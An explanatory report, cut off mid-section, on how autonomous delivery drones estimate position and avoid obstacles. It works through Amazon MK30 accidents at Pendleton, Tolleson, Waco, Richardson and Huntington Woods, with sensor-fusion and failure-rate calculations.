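# Robustness of autonomous drone perception and navigation in crowded cities

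## How a drone finds its way through a city

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies without a person steering it. Companies use these drones to carry parcels, police forces use them to get a camera to an incident, and engineers use them to inspect roofs, bridges and power lines. Much of this flying takes place beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where no pilot can see the aircraft and correct a mistake by eye. The drone must use its own sensors and stored data to work out where it is, what is in its way and where it could land.

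Robustness is the degree to which those answers stay accurate enough for safe flight when conditions differ from those the designers planned for. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the disturbance and the expected result. A drone may cope with losing satellite positioning for ten seconds but not for a minute, or with fog at cruising height but not over a garden.

Amazon told CNN in 2026 that its delivery service, Prime Air, flies nearly 6,000 drones a day. In August 2026 it had 11 US sites, each covering about 175 square miles. Greenawalt (2026) announced a sixfold expansion by year's end for the company in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*. Britain is far more cautious, with a cap of 100 deliveries a day at Amazon's only site there, as Popa (2026) reported in *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America*. The available figures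 for two competitors are running totals, which can't be compared directly with Amazon's daily rate. Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal*, from August 2026, put Google's sister company Wing at more than 1 million deliveries and Zipline, which began with medical supplies in Africa, at 2 million.

Planned traffic is much heavier than today's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed up to 1,000 Amazon deliveries a day from each of 22 sites in Texas, according to its *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*. That is 22,000 a day in one state, between three and four times what Amazon flies today. Wing's proposal for Houston has a ceiling of 75 launch sites with 400 deliveries a day each, or 30,000 a day in total, according to AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston*. These figures are ceilings in environmental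 reviews, and a service also needs other authorizations, according to eWeek's *Amazon Prime Air Eyes 500 US Cities, but FAA Hurdles Remain*.

### One delivery, from launch to return

Amazon's current aircraft, the MK30, is a good example because the FAA has published its flight profile. It weighs about 78 pounds, or 83 with the heaviest parcel it may carry. Six propellers lift it straight up, then it tilts and flies on its wings at about 67 miles an hour. The heights and times below come from the FAA's *Appendix G Coastal Resources*, part of a review of Amazon's plans for Florida, except the cruise times, which are calculated from the speed and the maximum range of 7.5 miles.

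| Stage | Height above ground | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical takeoff | 0 to 115 ft | 15 s |
| Change to winged flight, climb | 115 to about 200 ft | about 40 s |
| Cruise to the customer | about 200 ft | up to 7 min |
| Descent, change to hover | about 200 to 140 ft | about 30 s |
| Descent over the delivery point | 140 to 13 ft | 27 s |
| Vertical climb after the drop | 13 to 197 ft | 30 s |
| Climb and cruise home | about 345 ft | up to 7 min |
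| Final vertical descent | 197 to 0 ft | 35 s |

The flight starts with a stored map. Planning software assigns each drone a path before takeoff and keeps it clear of other flights. To meet FAA safety requirements, the path also avoids crowded places, such as roadways and public gathering spots. The map records what stood in the area when somebody last surveyed it.

On takeoff the drone needs its position, speed and attitude (how far it tilts and which way it points). A typical small drone gets these from a satellite receiver, an inertial measurement unit, a barometer and a magnetometer. The receiver uses GNSS, the family of satellite positioning systems that includes GPS. The inertial unit contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. The barometer gives height from air pressure, and the magnetometer serves as a compass. Sharifi, Ghazanfari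 and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, found that most drones under 55 pounds use GPS as their only navigation source for following a route and returning home, while some add inertial sensors as a second source. Amazon's MK30 is heavier, and the company calls its navigation system redundant.

During the cruise, the drone uses the same instruments to stay on its path and its cameras to look for other aircraft. Amazon reports that its onboard computer vision detects planes, helicopters, balloons and paragliders, including aircraft that don't broadcast their position. A separate traffic-management service keeps drones apart.

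The descent over a customer's garden is the hardest stage for perception. Satellite imagery may not show a clothesline or a trampoline, so the MK30 has to spot them with its cameras on the way down. It uses an obstacle detector together with a landing-site classifier (a model that sorts patches of ground into usable and unusable), and if a car has parked on the chosen place, it looks for another spot nearby. Wing's aircraft stays higher, hovering at 23 feet and lowering the parcel on a line. The climb needs as much care as the descent. CNN reported that in 2026 an MK30 rose into a fibre-optic cable just after making a delivery near Detroit.

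In the last few feet above the landing pad, a drone needs to know its distance to the ground, which a barometer measures badly because air pressure drifts. Lidar measures it directly by timing reflected laser light. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, paired one lidar with two metal switches that pushed in on contact with the ground, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, and its software registered a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. The MK30 did not have those switches when two MK30s shut down in the air at Pendleton, Oregon, in 2024.

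A contingency landing is an unplanned landing that a drone starts by itself when it cannot safely continue its flight. Amazon lists sudden wind, dust, a cell tower outage, emergency air traffic and multiple failures in redundant systems among the triggers. The drone switches to vertical flight along its planned route and descends slowly while its cameras and radar scan for people, animals, vehicles, poles and uneven or overgrown ground. Staff monitor every flight, but the onboard system can choose the landing spot without them.

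### State estimation

None of these instruments is good enough alone. An inertial unit gives readings many times a second, but its errors accumulate. A satellite receiver does not drift in this way, but its readings are less frequent and can jump. State estimation combines the readings into one running estimate of position, speed and attitude. Most autopilots use a Kalman filter for this, which alternates between predicting the drone's state and correcting the prediction with new measurements.

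ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, written for an early version of that open-source autopilot's filter, describes how the software estimates a drone's position. The software adds up the gyroscope readings to get the drone's orientation, which it uses to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down. It then corrects for gravity, adds up the accelerations to get speed, and adds up speed to get position. It also tracks how uncertain the prediction has become. Without measurements from other sensors to correct it, a filter of this kind builds up errors in speed and position that become too large within a few seconds.

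Then a satellite position arrives and the correction begins. In one dimension, say distance along a street, the update is:

`x_new = x_predicted + K (z − x_predicted)`

Here z is the sensor's reading and K, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1. With K at 0 the filter ignores the reading, and with K at 1 it drops its own prediction and adopts the reading whole. In between, K depends on which of the two is the more uncertain:

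`K = P / (P + R)`

P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error, squared) and R the variance of the sensor.

Suppose the prediction is 100 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and the receiver gives 104 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. Then K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 100.8 metres. A real filter updates many quantities at once and uses the correlations between their errors, so a satellite position can also correct the estimated tilt or gyroscope bias.

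The difference z − x_predicted, 4 metres in the example, is called the innovation. An innovation test rejects any reading whose innovation is too large to be plausible. A common limit is three standard deviations, or 3√(P + R), which is about 6.7 metres here. The 104-metre reading therefore passes, but the filter would reject a reading of 110 metres and the drone would fly on its prediction until a reading passed the test. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* gives the result as a ratio. The filter discards a reading if its ratio is above 1, and the ratios for good sensors usually stay below 0.3 in flight.

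The test is weakest just after a satellite outage, when it is most needed. It compares a reading with the drone's own prediction, and the limit widens as that prediction gets worse. If the typical error of the prediction grows to 10 metres during an outage, the limit rises to about 31 metres and K to 0.96. A reading that is wrong by 25 metres then passes and moves the estimate by 24 metres.

Designers also have to decide what the filter should do if it keeps rejecting one sensor, since either the sensor or the filter's estimate could be wrong. PX4, another open-source autopilot, treats satellite positioning as generally reliable by default. If the disagreement lasts long enough and there is no other source of position, the filter resets to the satellite reading. An alternative setting avoids such resets as long as other estimates remain, which suits flights where the satellite signal may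 be false or permanently lost. Neither setting helps at start-up, when the filter has no earlier estimate to compare with. PX4 cannot detect a faulty satellite position then, so the operator has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map.

Extra sensors help only if the software compares them. In its basic form, the PX4 autopilot runs one filter and switches to a spare sensor when data stop arriving, which does not protect against a sensor that keeps sending wrong data. PX4 can also run several filters side by side. With two inertial units and two magnetometers, it runs four filters, one for each combination, and uses the filter whose data agree best.

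### Learned models and hand-written rules

Engineers write the state estimator, the flight controller and the fail-safe rules line by line. One fail-safe rule sets what the drone does when it loses its radio link. Sharifi and colleagues list hovering, returning home and landing as the usual options. Anyone with access to the code can read such a rule and check the drone's behaviour against it.

Developers build an image model by showing it many labeled example pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing down what a dog or a clothesline looks like from 100 feet. Its performance then depends on how closely the scene below resembles those pictures. Amazon states that the MK30's perception system uses machine learning to identify humans, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. A perception system can also use machine learning for only some of its tasks.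 In 2019, Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* described stereo vision for static objects such as chimneys and machine learning for moving ones such as paragliders. Stereo vision uses geometry to compute an object's distance from two or more views, so it can work without recognizing the object.

Amazon has also added a separate monitoring computer that tracks the primary flight-control algorithm. If it finds an anomaly, it hands control to a backup controller and sends the drone home. This is a sensible protection against control faults, but it would help less if the cameras missed a cable, because the flight controller could be working correctly as the drone flew into it.

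Amazon mostly discloses what each part does and how much testing it carried out. The MK30 made more than 6,300 test flights totalling 1,070 hours, and engineers switched off motors and sensors in mid-flight to see whether it kept control. Amazon's accounts of the aircraft and its landing procedure omit the share of people or wires that the detector misses, the pictures used to train it, and the method of state estimation. An outsider can therefore examine the estimation method of PX4 or ArduPilot in detail but must largely trust Amazon about the MK30's. Amazon's drones now make roughly as many flights in a day as the MK30 made in testing, so a failure that occurs once in 20,000 flights could easily have been missed in testing and would now occur about twice a week.

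### Three kinds of fault

An adversarial fault is misbehaviour caused by someone who deliberately manipulates the drone's inputs, signals or training data. Spoofing is an example: a person on the ground transmits false satellite signals and the receiver computes a position the drone does not have. (Jamming is cruder and only drowns the true signal out.)

Contextual faults are unintentional and occur when a drone encounters surroundings its system was not prepared for. A crane put up after the last survey can cause such a fault. Two MK30 drones hit a crane near Phoenix in October 2025.

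A device-level fault starts in the drone's own sensors, processor, software or mechanical parts. For example, a gyroscope may suddenly register a slow rotation that is not happening, which makes the estimated tilt drift away from the real one.

The classes describe causes, and a single event can have more than one. FLYING Magazine's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City* recounts that some months after the MK30 began flying from Tolleson, Arizona, in November 2024, specks of dust interfered with its sensors and Amazon stopped the service for two months. If a drone had crashed because of the dust, the accident would have been both contextual, because the air was dusty, and device-level, because the error began in the drone's own sensors. Both descriptions are useful, because an operator can respond by not flying on dusty days and an engineer can respond by changing the sensor or its software.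 Deliberate interference can also combine with the surroundings, since a jammer too weak to matter over open fields may disrupt navigation in a street where buildings already block half the satellites.

### What a city changes

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites, and more satellites generally give a better fix. By default, PX4 requires at least six satellites and a typical horizontal error under 3 metres, sustained for ten seconds, before it uses the data. Tall buildings reduce the number of usable satellites and increase the error. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) describes how buildings both block and reflect signals. Reflection is often the worse problem. A reflected signal travels further than the straight line, so the satellite seems more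 distant than it is and the computed position shifts, but the receiver gives no sign of the error. The survey describes lidar and visual SLAM (building a map from camera images while locating the drone within it) as promising substitutes, which make navigation depend more on perception.

Cities also contain obstacles that are harder to detect. Cables, poles and crane arms are thin and fill only a few pixels of a camera image until the drone is close. Many obstacles are also temporary, and no map stays current with scaffolding, parked vans and washing. After the crane collision, Amazon said that it had found no fault in the drones or their technology, but it added what it called enhanced visual landscape inspections, in which people check for moving obstructions that the map and cameras might miss.

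Experience so far covers only some of these conditions. Amazon's drone sites at Tolleson, Ruskin and Pontiac are in the suburbs of Phoenix, Tampa and Detroit, where most customers have a garden and few buildings rise above the flight path. A good record there is weak evidence that drones would do well among towers, where the satellite signal is poorer and level, empty ground is scarce.

The shortage of empty ground also makes the simplest fail-safe rule, landing when in doubt, less safe. A drone that has lost track of its position can come straight down over farmland with little danger to anyone, but over a shopping street, an 80-pound drone with six spinning propellers would land among pedestrians. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on a camera model recognizing them in time.

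## Two drones that shut down in the air: Pendleton, 2024

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones switched off their propellers about 200 feet above the ground, within four minutes of each other, and fell. Without working propellers, they could not make even a badly placed emergency landing. The crashes, which injured nobody, happened at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, where Amazon rehearses deliveries and flies durability and reliability tests under approvals described in the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2022). Amazon says its trials at this closed site push the aircraft to its limits, but the first drone was on an ordinary flight, returning to the landing pad after dropping a parcel at a dummy house.

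### From a software update to a fall

In May 2025, Bloomberg reconstructed the crashes from documents of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. Claims Journal reprinted the report under the title *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*. Amazon had updated the drones' software. As the first drone began its landing sequence, its lidar gave a false height. The software registered a landing and stopped all six propellers, as it should after a landing, while the drone was still at 217 feet. Four minutes later the other drone did the same at 183 feet, over a taxiway. Both drones failed near 197 feet, the height at which the final vertical descent starts in the FAA's published flight profile.

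The NTSB has two entries for MK30 events at Pendleton that day, according to TallyAero's *N265PA* (2026). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause for one of them, WPR25LA063, as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The agency described the result as "a loss of engine power in flight", which here means that the software turned off working motors.

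A false touchdown at 217 feet should have been easy to catch. If the drone's predicted height and its lidar each have a typical error of 1 metre, an innovation test with a limit of three standard deviations rejects any reading more than 4.2 metres from the prediction. This reading was wrong by about 66 metres. Either the landing check used the lidar directly, without such a test, or the state estimate had already dropped to match the bad readings. That can happen if the error grows slowly, or if the filter resets to a sensor it has rejected for too long. Without knowing Amazon's estimation method, an outsider cannot tell which happened.

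Over a city, the same error could kill someone. Amazon's drones normally land only at their own sites, but a contingency landing can take place anywhere along the route, and the software has to recognize touchdown there too. If it registered touchdown too early, the drone, which weighs nearly 80 pounds, would fall on whatever was below. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 217 feet would hit the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 80 miles an hour.

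The MK30's other protections offer little help in those seconds. Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries* reports that Amazon tested in-flight failures by stopping a motor, a speed controller or a propeller. Those tests prepare the drone for the loss of one propeller, but the false landing stopped all six at once. A contingency landing also needs thrust, which the drone no longer had.

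### Was it raining?

Bloomberg reported that both drones were flying through light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the agency's final report records no rain in the area that day.

Rain can produce this kind of error. At 217 feet, the lidar's echo from the ground takes about 0.44 microseconds to return, while an echo from a raindrop one metre below the sensor takes less than 0.01. The raindrop's echo is usually weak, so the software can filter it out by ignoring echoes below a set strength. Lowering that threshold makes the lidar less likely to miss dark ground, which also reflects poorly, but lets in more raindrops. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the update increased the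 sensors' sensitivity, which would fit this explanation, although that article is a summary of Bloomberg's.

Both accounts could be accurate if the NTSB took its weather data from a station that missed the rain. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on another MK30 crash at Pendleton, two months later, gives the weather at the airport, one nautical mile from the crash and 20 minutes after it. If investigators did the same in December, a light shower could have missed the station or ended before the observation. RecallCheck's copy of the December entry lists visual conditions, but that category is based on visibility and cloud and doesn't rule out light rain. This explanation is inference, and neither news report settles whether the drones were wet.

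If it was raining, the rain was part of the cause, and Amazon could have avoided the crashes by not flying the new software in wet weather. If it was dry, the update was enough to cause the crashes by itself, and a weather limit would not have prevented them. Bloomberg did not report how often the new software had flown before, so the timing does not help decide between the two. After many safe flights, two failures in four minutes would point to the conditions that morning. If these were the first flights, the software alone could explain both.

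### The missing switches

A false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors of Amazon's previous model, the MK27, if Bloomberg's anonymous source described it correctly. At least one of that drone's two contact prongs, known as "squat switches", had to agree with the lidar in the two-out-of-three vote:

| Situation | Lidar | Switch A | Switch B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | ground | pressed | pressed | landed |
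| In flight, lidar wrong | ground | free | free | still flying |
| In flight, lidar wrong, one switch jammed | ground | pressed | free | landed (false) |
| In flight, both switches jammed | air | pressed | pressed | landed (false) |

At Pendleton, the lidar was wrong but both prongs would have been hanging free, so the vote would have been two to one for staying in the air. The case for a contact sensor is strong because light rain, dust or a change to the lidar software cannot press a metal prong. The table also shows the risk of relying too heavily on prongs, since two jammed switches would outvote a working lidar, and the same mud or hard landing might jam both.

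Amazon's reason for removing the switches is unclear. Bloomberg noted that engineers often save cost and weight by dropping parts they consider redundant, and one of its sources suggested that a change in delivery method played a part. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, so it enclosed the propellers. The MK30 has more exposed propellers and releases the parcel from the air, so it has less need to detect contact in a garden, but it still has to land at the end of every flight.

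Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

Kudrna has a point, since the argument for the switches assumes that the MK30 would also have kept the MK27's voting rule. The switches would not have helped if the software had let lidar readings override them. But Kudrna did not say what was wrong with the reasoning about the vote, and whatever replaced the switches did not prevent two shutdowns in December.

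Amazon has since changed the system. Kudrna said that it now uses multiple sensor inputs, so an errant lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, but she declined to describe how they work. By making this change, Amazon in effect accepted the criticism that lidar alone should not be able to stop the motors. The second sensor need not be a metal prong, since even a barometer could have exposed the error at Pendleton. Air pressure falls by roughly 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height, so it would have been about 8 hectopascals lower at 217 feet than on the pad. Pressure drift makes a barometer unreliable for the last few feet, but the weather rarely changes the pressure by 8 hectopascals during a flight of 15 or 20 minutes.

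Some drones need to be able to stop their motors in the air, although banning this would be simpler. AAIB (2025), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a light-show drone that climbed out of its permitted area while flying in a swarm of 540. Its motors cut out automatically at 196 metres, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the zone that the operator had kept clear. Cutting the power may be the least bad way to stop a runaway drone. But after a landing, the software can wait for a second kind of evidence before it stops the motors, because a few more seconds of spinning propellers on a closed landing pad do little harm.

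### Why two sensors may fail together

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it fails separately from the first. Suppose that each of two sensors gives a false landing signal once in 10,000 flights, and that the motors stop only if both do so on the same flight. These numbers are assumptions, since Amazon has not published failure rates. If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur is:

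`1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000`

At Amazon's current rate of nearly 6,000 flights a day, that would happen about once in 46 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both. With p as the failure rate of one sensor and β as the shared fraction, the probability becomes:

`P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²`

The shared part, βp, is 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The other part, the chance that both sensors fail by coincidence, is less than 1 in 100 million, which is negligible. Both sensors would now fail together about once in 100,000 flights, which at Amazon's rate is every 17 days. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Halving the shared fraction would halve the risk, but adding a third sensor with the same weakness would barely reduce it, because that would make only the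 coincidences rarer.

Weather can make two sensors fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose that it rains on 1 flight in 100, and that each sensor fails on 1 rainy flight in 100 and never on a dry one. Each still fails once in 10,000 flights overall, but both fail together once in a million flights. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, because all the failures happen in the rain.

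Whether Amazon has eliminated the problem, as it claims, therefore depends on which sensors it combined. Rain or dust that interferes with a lidar may also interfere with a camera, whereas a barometer doesn't use light. Even very different sensors can fail together if they share a power supply, processor or software.

In a British crash, one fault disabled both a drone's motors and the emergency parachute meant as a backup. The drone, a Phoenix Wings Orca, had a flight termination system that could cut the motors, put the aircraft into a spin and release a parachute. According to AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), the system was meant to activate automatically if the drone descended faster than 2,000 feet a minute. Two pilots had hand controllers, and the safety pilot's was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. Once the drone came within range of that controller, a software bug allowed the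 setting to take effect. This cut power to the motors and disabled the parachute system, so the drone fell from 60 metres without control (AAIB, 2025).

A single software fault can also affect many aircraft. The Pendleton drones had separate lidars and motors, but the update still brought down both aircraft. In a delivery fleet, a rain shower could bring down several drones before staff worked out why the first one fell. This is a reason to release new software to a few aircraft at a time.

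### Dust, the pause and the return to service

Dust caused a similar problem near Phoenix. Amazon says that in "extremely rare cases" dust could make the MK30's altitude data inaccurate, but that this never led to a safety event in flight. The company discovered the problem after it began flying in Arizona, where the dry air held more dust than the air in Texas. Airborne dust scatters laser light much as raindrops do.

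After the December crashes, Amazon paused its test flights to change the software but kept delivering to customers in Texas and Arizona for another month, until 17 January 2025. The company said it had delivered safely and legally until then, in a statement reproduced in UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash*. FLYING describes the December software as an upgrade under test, so the customer fleet may not have been using it.

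Amazon also told Chain Store Age that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause, and later gave dust as the explanation. The crashes could still have been a secondary reason. Which reason was primary matters little for safety, because the dust and the crashes both pointed to the same weakness in measuring height.

Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton on 21 February, during the pause, with nearly the reverse of December's fault. Amazon had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area to test a contingency landing. When an employee flew a second drone over the MK30, the MK30 detected it, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of the cart, but did not explain in its report why the drone took off again. The drone may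 have failed to register the landing, but this is unproven.

On 12 March the FAA approved a demonstration test plan for the MK30. The agency told FLYING that the plan "validates numerous software updates, including updates to the altitude sensing systems". Deliveries resumed around the beginning of April, after more than 5,000 test flights with the improvements, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. That much testing is useful but gives little assurance against rare failures. Even if none of 5,000 flights had produced a false landing signal, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700 at the 95% confidence level. Flights in heavy dust and rain would reveal more about this fault than the same number in clear air, but Amazon's total does not separate the two.

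## Obstacles missing from the map: a crane, two cables and an apartment wall

Between October 2025 and November 2026, five Amazon MK30 drones in customer service flew into obstacles. Two hit the same crane, two hit overhead cables and one hit an apartment building. Most of the evidence suggests that these collisions came from contextual faults, unlike the Pendleton crashes, which began with a wrong reading inside the drone.

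### Two strikes on one crane

The crane strikes happened near Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool for public accident records, reproduces the NTSB's account of them. Amazon told investigators that its ground crew normally scans the surroundings from a rooftop in the morning and again around midday. That day the crew scanned too early to see the crane.

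| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre |
| about 06:58 | Amazon's crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 ft west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it, about 160 ft east of the crane |

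The crane was on the site during the scan, but nobody had raised it yet. It could have stood upright for about four hours before the next scan, due around midday. It had been up for about two hours when the first drone hit it.

The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived. Both drones suffered substantial damage, and a battery caught fire. The NTSB lists no injuries, although one person was checked for smoke inhalation, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026). The nearest weather observation, at 09:47, recorded calm wind and ten miles of visibility, so bad weather was not the reason.

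The second drone was still at the delivery centre when the first one collided. It left 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped, so a rule that halted departures whenever a drone stopped sending data would have kept it on the ground.

The planned flight height was about 200 feet, and the operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet, which left almost no margin even for a drone exactly on its planned path. The operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, but NTSB Reports shows that the first drone was still at about 200 feet when its data stopped. At cruising speed, it would have reached the crane about a second and a half later. Even in free fall, a drone drops only about 36 feet in that time, so an error in one of the heights is more likely than a sudden dive.

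The second drone's track is harder to interpret. The drone dropped about 145 feet in its last four seconds of data, or 36 feet a second, whereas the MK30 normally descends over a delivery point at less than 5 feet a second. It was flying east, and its last recorded position was east of the crane, so it had probably hit the boom and was falling. But a late attempt to dive under the boom would leave a similar track, and FLYING notes that the descent may have begun before the impact. A dive before the impact would mean that the drone had detected the crane.

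### A fault in the drones or in the plan?

Two days after the strikes, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents 300,000 American pilots and aircraft owners, cited them in an argument about Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for routine BVLOS flights. AOPA (2025) wrote that two crashes within minutes, into the same obstacle, "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists", but said it did not want to speculate about the cause.

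The day after the strikes, Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona, completed the internal review that cleared its drones and technology, and announced that flights would resume the next day with extra visual inspections, according to CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

Amazon advertises the MK30's perception system as able to detect and avoid obstacles. If the system should have found a crane at cruising height, it appears to have failed twice in nine minutes. If it was never meant to find one, the drones may have worked as designed, but the route's safety depended on a person on a roof at seven in the morning. AOPA's description of the problem as "systemic" fits both cases, so the two positions are closer than they look. The new inspections make most sense in the second case.

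The repeat does carry information. Suppose that each drone independently has a probability p of failing to avoid a crane in its path. The probability that two in a row fail is:

`P(both fail) = p²`

If p were 1 in 10, both drones would fail in one pair out of 100. For both to fail in one pair out of 20, p would have to be about 22%. So if these were the only two drones to meet the crane, a low failure rate is hard to believe. But others may have passed it safely after workers raised it, which would lower the estimate. The two flights also shared a route, a map and the morning light, so a common cause is likely, which is AOPA's point.

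AOPA's argument from the crashes is weaker, because it wants drones to detect crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, and a stationary crane is a poor test of that. An aircraft usually moves against its background and may stand out against the sky, while a boom can blend into the buildings behind it. Amazon says that the MK30 has prevented collisions with crewed aircraft. According to FLYING's *Amazon Breaks From Commercial Drone Industry on Safety*, the company left the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, because it wants detection technology to be mandatory. That position is closer to AOPA's than to the rest of the drone industry's.

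As of late August 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause for either strike, and both entries had the status "factual report". The facts show that workers raised the crane after the scan, which Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* also notes, but they do not include what the cameras recorded or whether the software detected the boom.

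### Two cables over gardens

Seven weeks later, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, caught an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. Amazon had begun deliveries there that month. According to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, a video obtained by CNBC shows one of the six propellers getting tangled in the cable, after which the motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent. A drone without thrust cannot control its descent, so either some motors kept running or the cable carried part of the drone's weight.

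An Amazon delivery drone flew into an internet cable and had to make a contingency landing. The landing may well have worked, and an Amazon spokesperson said "This was not a crash" because the drone had landed as designed. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon paid for the repair. Amazon itself reported the strike to the FAA, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*.

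Nearly the same thing happened on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, but the outcome was worse. Jim Brennan reached his back garden as the drone was leaving after delivering his wife's order. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did", he told the local television station WXYZ, which reported the crash in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage*. The cable knocked off a propeller, and the drone came down on the neighbour's garage, where it stuck between the roof and an electrical cable. The power company had to help remove it.

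The FAA's preliminary report describes the same sequence, saying the drone "struck a fiber cable, a residential garage, and became entangled in power lines", according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Amazon said the drone had "landed" on the garage. Logan Coomes, the neighbour, asked what would have happened if it had come down on a summer night with his family in the backyard.

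In both places the drone came down past the cable safely and hit it on the way up. If it had descended and climbed along exactly the same vertical line, it would have hit the cable on the way down. So either the drone shifted sideways before climbing, perhaps because of wind or a correction over the drop point, or the cable moved. A shift of a metre or two would be enough to bring a propeller under a cable it had just missed.

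A drone could reduce this risk, even without recognizing cables, by climbing through the same column of air it just descended through. It would need to hold its position closely near the ground, and a cable swinging in the wind could still hit it.

### A wall in Richardson

The accident in Richardson, near Dallas, doesn't fit the pattern. At about 5 p.m. on 4 February 2026, an MK30 hit the outside of an apartment complex and fell onto a walkway, where it lay smoking. Firefighters found no fire, according to FOX 4's *Amazon delivery drone crashes in North Texas*. In Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, Cessy Johnson, a resident who was filming the drone, said that it moved slowly towards the building before pieces fell. Amazon said that the drone was in vertical flight.

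An apartment wall is large, permanent and easy to map, and a slow drone needs little room to stop, so the usual explanations for a late detection don't apply. The drone may have had the wall on its map but miscalculated its own position. Its cameras may have misjudged the distance, which can happen with a blank or reflective surface. A control fault could also have pushed it sideways. Amazon had begun flying in Richardson only weeks earlier, so the new map data may have contained an error. Without the flight data, there is no good way to choose among these explanations.

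### What the inquiries have established

| Accident | Established | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Tolleson, October 2025 | Workers raised the crane after the scan; both drones were on a route planned at about 200 ft | Probable cause; whether either drone detected the boom |
| Waco, November 2025 | The drone hit a cable after a delivery | The FAA's findings; why the drone did not avoid the cable |
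| Richardson, February 2026 | The drone hit a wall in vertical flight | Any cause; the result of Amazon's investigation |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | The drone hit a cable, then a garage and power lines | The FAA's findings; why the drone did not avoid the cable |

The NTSB decided not to investigate the Waco incident, which it classed as a "non-action event". Carmody (2026) reported in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* that the agency was still gathering information about Huntington Woods three days after the crash. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says both the FAA and the NTSB are investigating, so the NTSB may have opened an inquiry since, or the wording may be imprecise.

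Most of what the public knows about Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods comes from residents who filmed with their phones. There may have been other strikes that nobody filmed. The FAA told Javed, a reporter in Detroit, that operators must report an incident if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. If a drone snaps a cheap cable and lands on a lawn, the operator might not have to report it. Javed's sources said that Huntington Woods was not Prime Air's first emergency in Michigan, but Amazon denies any earlier crash there.

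Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare, and per flight they are. It says it delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If that means between 200,000 and 900,000, the two known strikes that year amount to one in every 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries. At the current rate of nearly 6,000 flights a day, that would still mean a strike every few weeks or months. Two events are too few for a firm estimate, and any unreported strikes would raise it.

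### Stopping distance and pixels

To avoid an obstacle, a drone has to detect it from further away than the distance it needs to stop. That distance is the stretch it covers before it reacts plus the stretch it covers while braking:

`d = vt + v²/(2a)`

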